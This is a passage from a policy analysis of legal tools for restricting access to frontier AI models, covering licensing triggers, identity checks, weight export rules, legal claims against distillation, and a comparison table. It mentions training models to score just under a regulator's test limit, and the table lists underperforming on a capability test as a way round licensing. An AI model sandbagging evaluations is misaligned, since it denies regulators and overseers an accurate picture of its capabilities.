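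Support for giving the government some power to restrict AI models is wider than the disputes in June suggest. Anthropic said in its statement on the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, a right to go to court and perhaps a congressional override. It names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts. The Congressional Research Service asks whether Congress should require tests before release, and cites a bill that would require some evaluations.

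Writing the trigger would be the hard part. If the regulator publishes its test, developers can plan for it, but they can also train a model to score just under the limit. A secret test is harder to game, but a company that fails it has little basis for challenging the result in court. For export controls, Mayer Brown suggests a compromise in which the government identifies the technical features that worry it, then publishes them as a new category of controlled technology. A similar procedure could work for domestic licences. The regulator would still have to account for users who raise a model's score after release with better prompts and tools, as happened in the hacking exercises discussed earlier.

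A regulator can examine the handful of frontier models that appear each year, but not every model distilled from them. A licensing law would probably need a first filter, such as a short automated test for every sizeable model, with a full review only for those that do well. Compute could serve as another filter, but a regulator that relied on it alone would miss the models distilled from R1.

### Identity checks and controls on weights

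A law could also require every provider of a sufficiently capable model to run the kind of customer checks that OpenAI and Anthropic run on security professionals as company policy. The Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for computing power in January 2024. It would require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those who train large models.

Identity checks don't by themselves distinguish a distilled model from a frontier one, so legislators would have to attach them to a test of a model's ability or a list of models. They also work only for hosted models, although checks by cloud companies would reach some users of large open-weight models, which often need rented servers. Those checks would miss small distilled models, which run on a laptop. Identity checks are also vulnerable to fraud. Distillers have allegedly used thousands of false accounts,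 and people who want a model for an attack have at least as much reason to lie.

Earlier, in January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, but exempted published weights. Just Security notes that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Like the state laws, the rule would not have covered a distilled model, because the model's own training uses too little compute.

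Export law is an odd tool for sorting the public into tiers. It can keep a model from foreign nationals, including those who live in the United States, but it gives no ground for withholding one from an American citizen. American users lost Fable under the June directive only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. If the company had already checked every customer's nationality, an American criminal could have kept access while a hospital in Toronto lost it.

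### Legal remedies against distillation

A restricted tier also needs some protection against people who copy its models through their outputs. American companies often call this copying theft. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) examines the possible legal claims and finds that most fit the practice poorly.

Contracts are the most direct way to enforce access tiers. Distilling a provider's model into a competing one often breaks the terms of service that the customer accepted, and the provider can close the account. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, not someone who later downloads the distilled model. An American company will also find it hard to collect damages from a laboratory in China.

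Copyright protects the provider's software, but distillation doesn't copy that software. American law doesn't treat an AI system as an author, so copyright covers a model's answers only if a person contributed enough to them. Sokhansanj argues against extending copyright to the answers, because AI companies would then control text they didn't write. Patents don't help providers either, since training on a model's answers doesn't by itself use a patented method, and the leading laboratories haven't claimed that it does.

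Trade secret law protects only information that is kept secret, and anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. The best precedent for the companies is *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a claim over the mass copying of insurance quotes that were individually public but together revealed a large part of a private database. Sokhansanj thinks the case is too different from distillation because it involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code.

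Sokhansanj adds that the trade secret claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained complete hidden reasoning, but he saw no evidence of that in July 2026. OpenAI has since described a campaign to obtain this material, but it hasn't shown that the campaign succeeded. If OpenAI could show that, the claim would look considerably better than when he wrote.

He considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, more promising. Breaking the terms of service is generally not enough to violate it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that liability depends on whether a user entered a part of a system that was closed to him, not on why he wanted the information. A distiller with a valid account may be within the law, but one who returns under a false name or through a proxy after the provider has cut him off may be breaking it. In *United States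 v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public state website to extract protected records.

Congress could also authorise sanctions through the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April. Sokhansanj expects sanctions to work better as punishment than as prevention. They might still make American companies reluctant to host or build on a sanctioned developer's open-weight models, though copies already downloaded would keep working.

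He would prefer the government to help laboratories share information about fraudulent accounts and to issue guidance that such sharing doesn't break competition law. He also wants evidence on how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities before Congress goes further. These priorities are sensible if the aim is to stop fraud. They do less to keep the restricted tier several months ahead, because honest customers can also collect answers useful for distillation, and a lawsuit filed after the student model is public comes too late to contain it.

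### Which rules restrict access now

These laws and rules differ most in how they treat a strong model trained with little compute, and in how much of them can still be enforced after someone publishes a model's weights.

| Instrument | Trigger | Distilled models | Open-weight models | Easiest way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Mostly missed by compute, reachable by designation | Covered, but nobody can recall copies | Use a small student |
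| California's law | $10^{26}$ FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Missed unless the student itself passes the limit | Covered | Use a small student |
| New York's 2025 bill | $10^{26}$ FLOP and $100 million, or distillation from such a model | Covered if compute cost more than $5 million | Covered | Keep the student cheap |
| August framework, as reported | Closed, state of the art, national security risk | Unclear | Exempt | Decline to take part, or publish the weights |
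| June directive | Two named models | Missed unless named | Not tested | Use another provider's model |
| Capability licence (proposed) | Results of dangerous-ability tests | Covered if tested | Covered only before release | Underperform on the test, or release abroad |
| Identity checks | Opening an account | Only if hosted | Missed, except on rented servers | False identity |
| 2025 rule on exporting weights (not enforced) | Closed weights above $10^{26}$ FLOP | Missed unless the student itself passes the limit | Exempt | Distil or publish |
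| Claims against distillers | Fraudulent access or breach of contract | Target how the developer obtained the data | Don't remove copies | Operate from abroad |

Of these laws and rules, only US export control law has taken a frontier model away from the general public, for less than three weeks and on a disputed reading of the statute. The European Commission has a clearer power to restrict or recall a model, but it must justify each use of that power. California's law requires reports but lets the company decide who gets access. The June order, the August framework and the September accord call for voluntary tests and audits, although the directive against Anthropic made the order and the framework harder to refuse.

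None of these rules bans selling a model because it is at the frontier, or requires a company to offer the public a smaller one. Under the laws described here, OpenAI could sell GPT-6 Astra to anyone in California once it had published the required documents. A legislature that wanted the strict version of the proposal would have to write that ban and apply it before a model's release, because nobody can recall published weights.
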